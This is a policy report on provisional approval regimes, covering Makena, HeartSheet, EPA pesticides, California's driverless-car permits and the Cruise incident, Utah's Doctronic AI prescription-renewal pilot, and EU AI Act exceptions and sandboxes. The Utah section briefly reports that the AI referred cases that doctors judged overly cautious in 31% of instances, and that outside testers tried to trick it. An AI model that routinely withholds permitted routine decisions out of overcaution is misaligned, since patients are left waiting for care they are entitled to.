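That trial, called PROLONG, enrolled nearly four times as many women, mostly outside the United States. Its results in 2019 showed that the drug had no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on illness and death among newborns. A committee of outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA's drug centre formally proposed it in October 2020, and within days the company asked for a hearing. The FDA agreed to one in August 2021 and held it in October 2022.

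*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) sets out the arguments. Covis Pharma, which had bought Makena's previous owner, accepted that PROLONG had not confirmed a benefit. It argued that the women in PROLONG had been at lower risk than those in the first trial, and pointed to a group of 87 higher-risk women who seemed to have done better on the drug. Covis wanted to keep selling Makena to such women while it ran another trial. The FDA's drug centre replied that Covis had chosen its analyses after seeing the data, and that the first trial's data did not support one of them. It also argued that Makena exposed women to risks such as blood clots without a demonstrated benefit. In its hearing slides, the FDA estimated that another trial would take at least ten years.

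The advisers voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market during a new study. Several stressed that the two trials had conflicting results, so nobody had proved the drug useless. The decision therefore depended on the burden of proof, and Makena would probably still be on sale if the FDA had needed proof that it did not work.

Covis then offered to withdraw Makena but asked for 21 weeks to wind down sales, according to Citeline's *End Of An Accelerated Approval Odyssey*. The FDA instead ordered the drug off the market immediately on 6 April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). This was twelve years after the FDA approved it and more than three years after the trial failed. Congress had passed a faster withdrawal procedure in December 2022, but it did not apply to cases already under way.

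Makena is an extreme case. HHS OIG examined 24 drugs for its 2025 report, and the approvals of only three, including Makena, raised concerns. That proportion probably overstates the problem, because the inspectors had picked ten of the 24 after interviewees named them as worrying.

### Two Japanese products that failed in 2024

HeartSheet is a patch of muscle cells, grown from the patient's own tissue, for severe heart failure. Its maker, Terumo, had tried it on seven patients. Their hearts' pumping ability was unchanged in five and worse in two. Japan still approved it for five years in September 2015 and asked for data on 60 treated patients and 120 comparison patients. Halfway through, Terumo had recruited fewer than ten patients, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. The authorities gave Terumo three more years.

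Terumo submitted data on 49 treated patients and 102 comparison patients, still short of the target. In July 2024 the health ministry announced that HeartSheet had not qualified for full approval, because it had neither delayed death from heart disease nor improved the heart's pumping ability. Terumo decided the next day to stop selling it. Each treatment had cost about $99,000, which national health insurance covered (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025, *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*).

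Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked arteries in the legs, entered the market with better evidence. In a randomised, double-blind trial, 16 patients had ulcers, which improved in all 11 who received the therapy and in two of the five on placebo. Japan gave it conditional approval in March 2019, but a later study failed to confirm the effect, and the product left the market in 2024. By November 2024, two of the four regenerative products that Japan had approved this way had left the market, and the other two still had only conditional approval.

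Hakariya and colleagues think the final decision on HeartSheet was scientifically fair but doubt that it deserved its first approval. They note that Japan set up the scheme as part of its policy for economic growth. The scheme was slow, leaving HeartSheet on the market for almost nine years, but the deadline did help at the end. Terumo stopped selling HeartSheet within days of the ministry's decision, while Covis fought the FDA over Makena for years. This may be partly because far fewer patients used HeartSheet and far less money was at stake.

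### Pesticides and the missing list

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can register a pesticide conditionally, which lets a company sell it while producing data the agency still requires. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this system in 2013. Its report *Pesticides* concluded that the number of conditional registrations was unclear. The EPA's database gave officials no way to change a pesticide's status once the company had met its requirements, and staff had also classified other products as conditional, such as those that only needed a change to their packaging. GAO also could not determine to what extent the EPA ensured that companies submitted the missing data, or whether the agency reviewed the data.

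GAO had first raised the record-keeping problem in 1986, according to *Environmental advocates target possible flaws in EPA pesticide system* (2013). The EPA replied that its own 2012 review had found no effect on the safety of the products. That may be right, but an agency can't be confident that none of the outstanding studies matter until it knows which ones are outstanding. In *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*, NRDC, an environmental group that had campaigned on the issue, names four pesticides with poor follow-up, including the insecticide clothianidin. GAO's first recommendation was the modest one that every product manager should track conditional registrations in the same way. In *Conditional Registration* (2014), the EPA reported on how it had carried this out.

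Emergency exemptions for pesticides have a different weakness, which is that short permissions can be repeated indefinitely if the pest keeps returning. The EPA can let a state use an unregistered pesticide against an urgent threat, usually for up to a year, and the state can then apply again. Britain has a similar power. Its government otherwise bans outdoor use of the insecticide thiamethoxam because of the danger to bees, but it authorised the chemical for sugar beet every year from 2021 to 2024, before refusing in 2025.

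### Why the evidence comes late

A company that is already selling its product doesn't lose sales when a trial is slow, but could lose them all if the trial fails. Deshmukh and colleagues add that manufacturers face few consequences for delay. Insurers often pay for the product in the meantime. In Spain, public reimbursement for the 26 European cancer medicines came after a median of 2.4 years, about two years before regulators typically decided their final status.

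An insurer can restore some of the pressure to produce evidence after approval by limiting coverage. In 2022 Medicare limited its coverage of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug with accelerated approval, to patients in certain clinical trials. In 2024 the manufacturer announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial. The coverage limit protected the public budget, but the trial would now never establish whether the drug benefits patients.

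Trials can become harder to run once a product is available, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to risk a placebo. At the hearing on Makena, a patient representative said that if offered a place in a randomised trial while the drug was on sale, "I would find a way to get it." The FDA called a placebo-controlled trial infeasible as long as Makena remained approved. One adviser feared instead that withdrawing the drug would discourage people from joining a trial. Companies' views on feasibility can also change. Makena's earlier owner had called another American trial unethical and infeasible, but three years later Covis proposed one as a reason to keep the drug on sale, as Citeline's *Makena Randomized, Controlled Trial Proposal Shows Evolution In Covis' Thinking* reported.

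Users may also resist withdrawal. At the Makena hearing, some patients credited the drug with helping them, and Covis cited support from medical organisations and groups representing minority women. Conditional approvals can also make it harder for regulators to refuse similar products later. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, over the objections of its own review team. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but was still unfinished eight years after the approval. By then the FDA had approved three similar drugs based on the same surrogate endpoint. A reviewer of one of them doubted the evidence but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

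According to Medical Economics, the 2022 audit mentioned more ordinary causes of delay, such as changes in standard treatment and in the ownership of drugs. Deshmukh and colleagues could not identify why individual trials were late, so their figures are consistent with the incentive explanation but don't prove it. Frontier model developers could have even less incentive to deliver evidence. If models last 10 to 15 months, as critics of an FDA for AI have argued, a developer given the FDA's usual three and a half years could sell a model for its whole commercial life before the evidence was due.

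### Earlier access, and starting the trial first

The main argument for these schemes is that some of the drugs work, and patients with serious diseases cannot wait for proof. Pembrolizumab, now a standard treatment for melanoma and lung cancer, came through accelerated approval. So did the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, in January 2023. The FDA converted it to regular approval later that year, after a confirmatory trial verified its benefit. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues add that large randomised trials may be impractical or ethically difficult for rare cancers, so a stricter rule could leave those patients with nothing.

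Some withdrawals should also be expected. A scheme that never had to withdraw a drug would probably be approving only drugs that were already nearly proven. But judging whether the trade is worth it requires knowing how many patients took the drugs that worked and how much they gained, and comparing that with the harm and cost of the drugs that didn't work. A list of successful drugs doesn't provide this information, and neither do the cohort studies, which count drugs and deadlines.

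The American reforms of December 2022 try to keep early access while getting the evidence sooner. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw approvals more quickly. Gibson Dunn's *FDA to Require Confirmatory Trials Be Underway Prior to Accelerated Approval* (2025) reported that, in draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said it "generally intends" to require trials to be under way before approval. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval* adds that in some cases the agency may require the trial to have finished enrolling patients, though it may make exceptions for some rare diseases.

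Requiring the trial to start before approval addresses the recruitment problem directly, because patients join before they can get the drug elsewhere. It also makes the company commit money while it still needs the regulator's permission. Gibson Dunn, a law firm, warns that starting earlier could be costly and slow. Small companies may suffer most. The head of the FDA's drug centre had defended approving eteplirsen partly by arguing that its maker would run out of research money without approval. Hakariya and colleagues still want Japan to adopt the same rule.

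It is too early to say how well the reform works. The FDA's guidance was still a draft in May 2026, and the American studies of delayed trials cover drugs approved before the law changed. A trial that is under way can still stall or fail, so the FDA will also have to use its new withdrawal power. For Lantern, the rule would mean hospitals were already enrolling patients when the permit began, and some of those hospitals had agreed to work without the system until the trial ended.

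## Which AI systems have already been released on provisional terms?

Regulators have already allowed several AI systems into use on provisional terms. Nearly all do one job, such as driving a car, reading an X-ray or renewing a prescription. The longest record is for driverless cars in California, where the state has issued permits since 2014 and withdrawn some.

### Driverless cars in California

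A company that wants to run driverless cars in California needs three permits in turn from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first is for testing with a safety driver, the second for testing without one, and the third for commercial deployment. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

California's DMV rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. The maker of an ordinary-sized vehicle must now complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and the maker of a heavy truck 500,000, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Both must also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The DMV will judge the substance of these documents. The federal regulator, by contrast,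 has only invited voluntary self-assessments and does not comment on them, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

The 100,000 test miles alone can't show that a car is safe. American drivers kill roughly 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so average human driving would cause about 0.0013 deaths over the test distance. A driverless car ten times as deadly would still have about a 99% chance of finishing the test without killing anyone. The evidence on severe harm has to come after deployment, so California's deployment permit is provisional in practice, although the state does not call it that.

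Manufacturers must keep reporting collisions, system failures, hard braking, stranded vehicles and miles driven. A 2021 federal order also requires companies to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

The DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in. It can also revoke a permit if the vehicles pose an "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define, according to Covington. A company must have its permit modified if it makes any of seven specified changes, such as operating on different days, and must then meet further mileage and safety-case requirements.

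### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state DMV had the company halve its fleet there while the agency investigated.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do in such cases. The woman was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles an hour, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

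Cruise employees met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the video the employees showed ended at the first stop, and nobody mentioned the second movement. The DMV heard about it from another agency and obtained the full recording on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to show regulators the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing it clearly. The employees did not point out the dragging, although more than 100 people at Cruise knew about it before the DMV meeting. The investigators blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive. But connection problems can't explain why Cruise also left the dragging out of its written crash report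 to NHTSA.

The DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, the section of the California Code of Regulations that applied at the time, normally required 30 days' written notice, with an exception for urgent risks to the public. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later, then recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November.

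In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, as well as $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more than the fines did, which suggests that withdrawing a permit can be a strong deterrent if the company needs it to operate.

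The DMV had the power to suspend Cruise from the start, but it lacked the facts for eleven days because it relied on the company to supply them. Several of the 2026 changes give it other ways to get information. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour before it opens a formal case. Emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

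### Robotaxis in 2026, and the federal cap

At the start of 2026, Waymo was the only company in California carrying paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Amazon's Zoox was offering free rides in San Francisco, and Tesla had permission only to test with a driver. In Waymo's own analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. Outsiders can check much of this analysis against the crash reports. The mileage is too small to compare deaths, since human drivers would have caused fewer than one on average over that distance.

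Monitoring by people outside the company has also worked. In 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, used cameras on its buses to catch Waymo cars repeatedly passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 vehicles that December.

Federal rules also limit vehicles with no steering wheel or mirrors, because they don't meet safety standards written for human drivers. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months, usually for two years. In 2020 it gave the first exemption for an automated vehicle to Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles that carry no people, and required the company to report on their operation. The cap limits how many people a bad design can hurt, but it slows the collection of evidence about rare harms.

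Companies would like looser federal rules. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress that aims to speed up deployment by setting federal safety standards and strengthening NHTSA's powers. California's rules may not last in their present form. The Teamsters union has vowed to challenge them in court, and leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them, according to Covington.

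### Health software in Germany, England and the United States

Since 2020, Germany's public health insurers have paid for certain health apps before their makers have proved that the apps work. An app must already meet the ordinary rules for medical devices and data protection. The maker then gives the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices early data and a plan for a proper study. If the institute finds a benefit plausible, it lists the app for twelve months and can extend the listing by up to another twelve. The institute removes the app from the list unless the study shows that it improves patients' health or care.

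By the end of 2024 the institute had listed 68 apps, according to the insurers' national association, and only 12 of them had proof of a benefit when they entered. About ten apps had left the list by then, but most provisionally listed apps that have reached a decision have moved to a permanent listing. Many of the apps are structured courses of therapy, such as for depression or back pain, rather than AI. The scheme is still relevant because, as under Japan's rules for regenerative medicines, a maker that does nothing loses its place, and with it the insurers' payments. The insurers' main complaint is that makers can set their own prices for the first year.

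The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to use, began early value assessments in 2022 for technologies that meet a real need and seem promising on limited evidence. NICE can advise against a product, restrict it to research, or recommend that hospitals use it while collecting specified data. In September 2023 it allowed nine AI products that outline healthy organs on scans before radiotherapy, provided a professional checks each outline. That month it also restricted AI for finding signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays to research, because there was too little evidence on patients referred by their family doctors. In January 2025 it allowed four tools that help staff spot fractures.

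The different answers show that products can fail NICE's entry standard. A missed fracture or a badly drawn outline is also easier for staff to catch than a patient wrongly reassured about cancer. But NICE only advises the health service and cannot take a product off the market, so its influence over makers depends on hospitals following its advice.

The FDA's main tools for AI devices apply after ordinary authorisation. A predetermined change control plan lets a maker update its model without a new application each time. The maker describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. A change outside the plan may need a new application. For Lantern, the invented hospital system, the plan might allow retraining on new patients' records if accuracy stays above a stated level, but not switching the system's use from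 adults to children.

Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a study of a device already on sale if, for example, the device's failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The maker must submit a plan within 30 days of the order and begin the study within 15 months of it. The study usually lasts no more than three years. The FDA's emergency power does not require a confirmatory trial, and section 522 fills that gap only if the FDA decides to use it. A model could also change several times before the study ends.

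In December 2025 the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO that is closer to a true conditional release. Makers of digital devices for chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure and depression, can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. In return they collect and report data on real patients. The devices go to patients in a Medicare experiment that pays for health results, and the FDA planned to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas. These data could quickly show whether devices malfunction. It will be harder to learn whether they help, because patients' blood pressure may fall just because someone is monitoring it. Separating the two effects would, as with hydroxychloroquine, require a comparison group.

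### Utah and the 250 patients

Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, a decision that the law reserves for clinicians. A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily waive certain rules for a company. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement covering the renewals with Doctronic, which runs an online AI health assistant. The signed text is still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026).

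A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. It either sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. It could renew 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Most are routine, but they included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and renewing either wrongly could be dangerous.

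The evidence at entry was weak for renewing long-term medicines. Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, whose authors included the company's two founders, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care involves different decisions from renewals, and the study measured agreement with clinicians rather than patient outcomes.

The agreement makes up for this with human review in three phases. A doctor must check every decision for the first 250 patients before any renewal reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI acts alone and a doctor checks every decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the agreement counts 250 patients in all. Fierce Healthcare's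 *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company would check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires review of all of them.

A review of 250 patients can find common mistakes but will probably miss rare ones. If the AI makes a dangerous error with one patient in 1,000, there is about a 78% chance that no such error occurs among the first 250 patients, and about a 29% chance that none occurs among all 1,250. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark, so the state has to wait until it sees the results to decide what is good enough.

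Utah published the first five months of results from its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

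The data sheet also gives a higher figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors found appropriate. But the second doctor saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. A second review of the approved cases might also have found mistakes. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had collected. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small.

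The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an earlier update written about three months after launch, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as minor to moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. There was no robust evidence of benefit at the time of the update because the state had left most measurements of benefit to later phases.

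### The medical board objects

In April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor still approved every renewal. It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks.

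This was a fair answer for the first phase, but it did not show whether the AI would be safe in later phases, when a mistaken renewal would reach the patient before a doctor saw it. Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in the first phase, so the AI had not yet renewed any prescriptions on its own.

The objections led to changes. In May the state considered making the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, lists stricter requirements on records and continuity of care, outside validation of Doctronic's data, clearer terms on liability and the removal of one drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two drugs were removed.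 The state and the board also set up a joint working group.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who sits on the state's advisory group, had criticised the contract as unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries, TechTarget reported. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, and it protects clinicians from professional discipline when they only lend their names to the AI's renewals. Mello also worried that a company might make significant changes to its tool after acceptance with less scrutiny than it faced at the start.

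The agreement runs for twelve months and can be extended once, by up to another twelve. The first year, counted from the last signature, ended on 24 October 2026. Either side could end the agreement earlier for any reason. If it lapses, Doctronic loses its protection from enforcement and the ordinary rules apply again. The federal government has left this to the state. The FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

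In October 2026 Utah approved three more clinical pilots, this time with outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). One company, Nolla Health, uses AI to prescribe eight acne creams and gels to patients who may never have been prescribed them before. A doctor reviews prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, weekly after the fact for the next 400, and then at least 10% of them each month. These review thresholds are lower than Doctronic's, but the treatments are also less risky. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

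The other two are August AI, which renews prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness, whose AI writes exercise plans for pelvic floor problems. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes how licensed professionals check the systems' work at first, then reduce their oversight in stages. Both companies need the regulators' written approval before they reduce oversight. This is better than relying on a count of patients, because a system can reach its 250th patient without having done well. But the state may struggle to give every pilot this much attention, since its slides for the board mention about 40 new proposals.

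### What a general-purpose model lacks

Each of these systems has one main task, so a regulator can write down what the system may not do. Utah could attach a list of drugs to its agreement, and California can bar a fleet from certain streets or from driving in fog. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks. Its developer can forbid certain uses, but someone then has to recognise each forbidden use from the text of a request, which is much harder than checking whether a drug is on a list.

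The outcomes of Waymo's and Doctronic's systems can also be counted, at least in part. Waymo's crashes can be divided by its miles. A doctor can say whether Doctronic should have renewed a prescription, and for something like a blood-pressure tablet, a second doctor will mostly agree. The developer of a hosted model can count requests but seldom the harms that follow, and many answers have no agreed standard of correctness. Two doctors may disagree, for example, about how a model should respond to a lonely teenager.

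Finally, each system has an operator that the regulator can identify and stop. Hosted general-purpose models come closer to sharing this feature than any of the others. But thousands of other companies may have built products on such a model, and each knows things about its own users that the developer doesn't. If a hospital's discharge software gives bad advice, the hospital, the software company and the model's developer each hold part of the record. An open-weight model may have no identifiable operator.

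Doctronic's service uses generative AI, which has far wider uses than renewing prescriptions. Utah's agreement covers only the renewals, and ordinary law still applies to the company's other services. A similar permission for one hospital's use of a frontier model would produce evidence about that use but would not restrict how everyone else uses the same model.

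## Which laws allow an AI system into use before the usual checks are complete?

Most provisional releases of AI so far have relied on laws written for cars, medical devices or prescriptions. A few laws and government rules written for AI itself also allow early use, in four legal forms. A derogation is an exception that lets an authority allow a system into use before its assessment is finished. A supervised trial lets a developer test a system on real people for a limited time. A waiver exempts a particular system from a rule. Under control after release, the developer needs no permission to launch, but an authority can intervene later.

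The EU's AI Act contains three of these forms. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the Act's wording since July 2026. The table compares the Act's main provisions with American ones.

| Form and provision | Who allows it | Grounds | Time limit | Monitoring | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogation: AI Act, Article 46 | A national authority | Exceptional reasons, such as protecting life | A "limited period", with no maximum | Nothing beyond the ordinary duties | The provider completes the assessment, or the Commission finds the permission unjustified |
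| Supervised trial: AI Act, Article 60 | A national authority, or its silence for 30 days | A testing plan that meets set conditions | Six months, plus six more | Incident reports and inspections | The test finishes, or someone stops it |
| Supervised trial: Texas sandbox | A state agency | An application setting out benefits and risks | 36 months, extendable | Quarterly reports | It expires, or the state removes the company |
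| Waiver: US budget office memorandum | The agency's own chief AI officer | The rule would raise overall risk or block critical work | None | The agency tracks and reports its waivers | The officer revokes it |
| Waiver: US directive on autonomous weapons | The Deputy Secretary of Defense | Urgent military need | None stated | None tied to the waiver | Not stated |
| Control after release: AI Act, Article 93 | Nobody has to | The Commission may act where "necessary and appropriate" | None | Documents and evaluations on request | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

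### A European exception for emergencies

Article 46 of the AI Act lets an authority allow a high-risk system into use while its conformity assessment is still under way. Normally, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must first complete this assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. High-risk systems are subject to the Act's heaviest duties and include many used in hiring, policing, border control and emergency services.

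A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, can authorise an AI system before the provider has finished its assessment. The authority must receive a justified request and have an exceptional reason related to public security, life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. For example, during a flood it could let a rescue service use a system that ranks emergency calls by urgency, even if the provider is only halfway through the assessment. The permission covers only that country, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

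The authority then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody objects, the authorisation counts as justified. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and companies concerned and then decides whether it is justified. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it. Article 46 does not suspend use of the system during this review, so the emergency could end before the Commission decides.

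If there is a specific and imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities can start using an AI system first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. Discarding the output makes sense for a face match that nobody has acted on yet, but it does little once a rescue service has sent its boats to the wrong village.

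Article 46 is stricter than the FDA's emergency power, which lets the agency accept weaker evidence than ordinary approval requires. The European authority can allow an AI system into use before the assessment procedure is finished, but only if it concludes that the system already complies with the ordinary requirements. Read literally, this rules out a system with promising but thin evidence, however great the need. Officials must also quickly reach the conclusion that the assessment was supposed to support.

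The procedure that Article 46 waives may not be very demanding. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself, by internal control, without an outside body. A provider confident in its system could often finish this assessment about as quickly as it could persuade an authority to grant an exception. Article 46 would help more where an outside body has to be involved, as it may for some biometric systems.

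The Article also lacks some of the medical schemes' protections, since it sets no maximum period and does not require a confirmatory study. Authorities could presumably add such terms to their authorisations, but some might not.

Article 46 would not cover Lantern, the invented hospital system, because medical devices and several other kinds of product have their own EU safety laws, and only the exceptions in those laws apply to them. Lantern's developer would have to rely on the EU's medical device regulation, which lets a national authority authorize the use of a device without a finished assessment in the interest of public health or patient safety.

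### What the 2026 delay changed

KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) gives 2 August 2026 as the AI Act's general starting date. A week before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they postponed the requirements because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

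Article 46 already applies, because the Omnibus did not postpone that part of the Act. But it will have almost no effect until December 2027, when the duty to carry out an assessment, from which it allows exceptions, begins to apply. The later date for regulated products makes little difference to Article 46, because exceptions for them mostly come from the laws that govern those products.

The Omnibus also clarified a transition rule that could allow far more unassessed systems into use than Article 46. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Selling one unit before that date extends this exemption to later units of the same type. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

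On the wording of the rule, the provider of a hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could keep selling it to private employers for years without an assessment, a monitoring plan or a duty to report serious incidents. Only the Act's outright bans would clearly apply. This is early release without conditions, so a provider in a hurry would do much better to launch before the deadline than to ask for an exception after it. The advantage will not last for every product, because many AI developers replace the underlying model every few months, and a big enough change brings the system under the full rules.

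### Testing on real people before a launch

Each EU country must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or with other countries. The developer and the authority agree on a plan covering the aims, methods, conditions and timetable. If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it will not face fines for breaching the AI Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. The authority can suspend the work if there is no way to reduce a significant risk.

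At the end of the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report, which the developer can use in its conformity assessment. Assessors must take the report "positively into account", so time in the sandbox should shorten the later procedure. The authority can publish the report only if the developer agrees. A developer whose system performed badly would have good reason to refuse, and hospitals or employers considering a similar system might never learn of its problems.

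The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to run a sandbox at EU level. It would cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include the assistants that frontier developers sell. But those developers have little reason to join, because they can usually launch an assistant without needing permission.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows real-world testing outside a sandbox. The developer needs approval for a testing plan, but if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority and explains why. Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave at any time and have their data deleted. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test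 impossible, provided the test has no negative effect on the people involved.

People must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If a serious incident occurs, the developer must fix the problem immediately, suspend the test until the problem is fixed, or end the test. Authorities can inspect without warning.

The Omnibus opened Article 60 to medical devices, alongside the existing rules on clinical studies, so Lantern's developer could run the missing trial under Article 60. Doctors would have to confirm each decision, because staff can disregard a recommendation to send a patient home but can't undo the harm after the patient leaves. A year might be long enough to measure common outcomes, such as unplanned returns to hospital, but probably not deaths, which are rare.

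The weakest part of Article 60 is that it treats an authority's silence as approval. This protects developers from slow officials, but many of the authorities are new, and the Omnibus cites delays in setting them up. If an office is overloaded, a test could be approved without anyone there reading the plan.

For AI in vehicles, aircraft and now machinery, the Omnibus lets each country decide whether to allow real-world tests. A country that allows them must adopt most of Article 60's protections, including consent and the time limit, but need not require that decisions be reversible. This omission is understandable, since a turn a car has made can't be undone, but it removes a protection from the products whose mistakes are most likely to injure someone immediately.

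### State sandboxes and the SANDBOX Act

American sandboxes mainly offer relief from rules that would otherwise block a product. Utah's 2024 law, under which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, lets a state office negotiate the terms with each company. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, sets up a more standard programme. A company applies to the state's Department of Information Resources, describing its system, the benefits, the risks and what it will do if something goes wrong. If the department approves, the company can test the system for up to 36 months.

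During that time, Texas may not punish the company for breaking the rules the state has waived. The company must report every quarter on how the system performs, how it is reducing risks and what users think of the system. A state council can recommend removing a company whose system poses an undue risk to public safety. Texas cannot waive the Act's own bans, such as the one on AI designed to encourage people to harm themselves. However, several models could be released and replaced within those three years.

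A state can waive only its own law, so Utah could not have excused Doctronic from federal device rules if the FDA had chosen to apply them.

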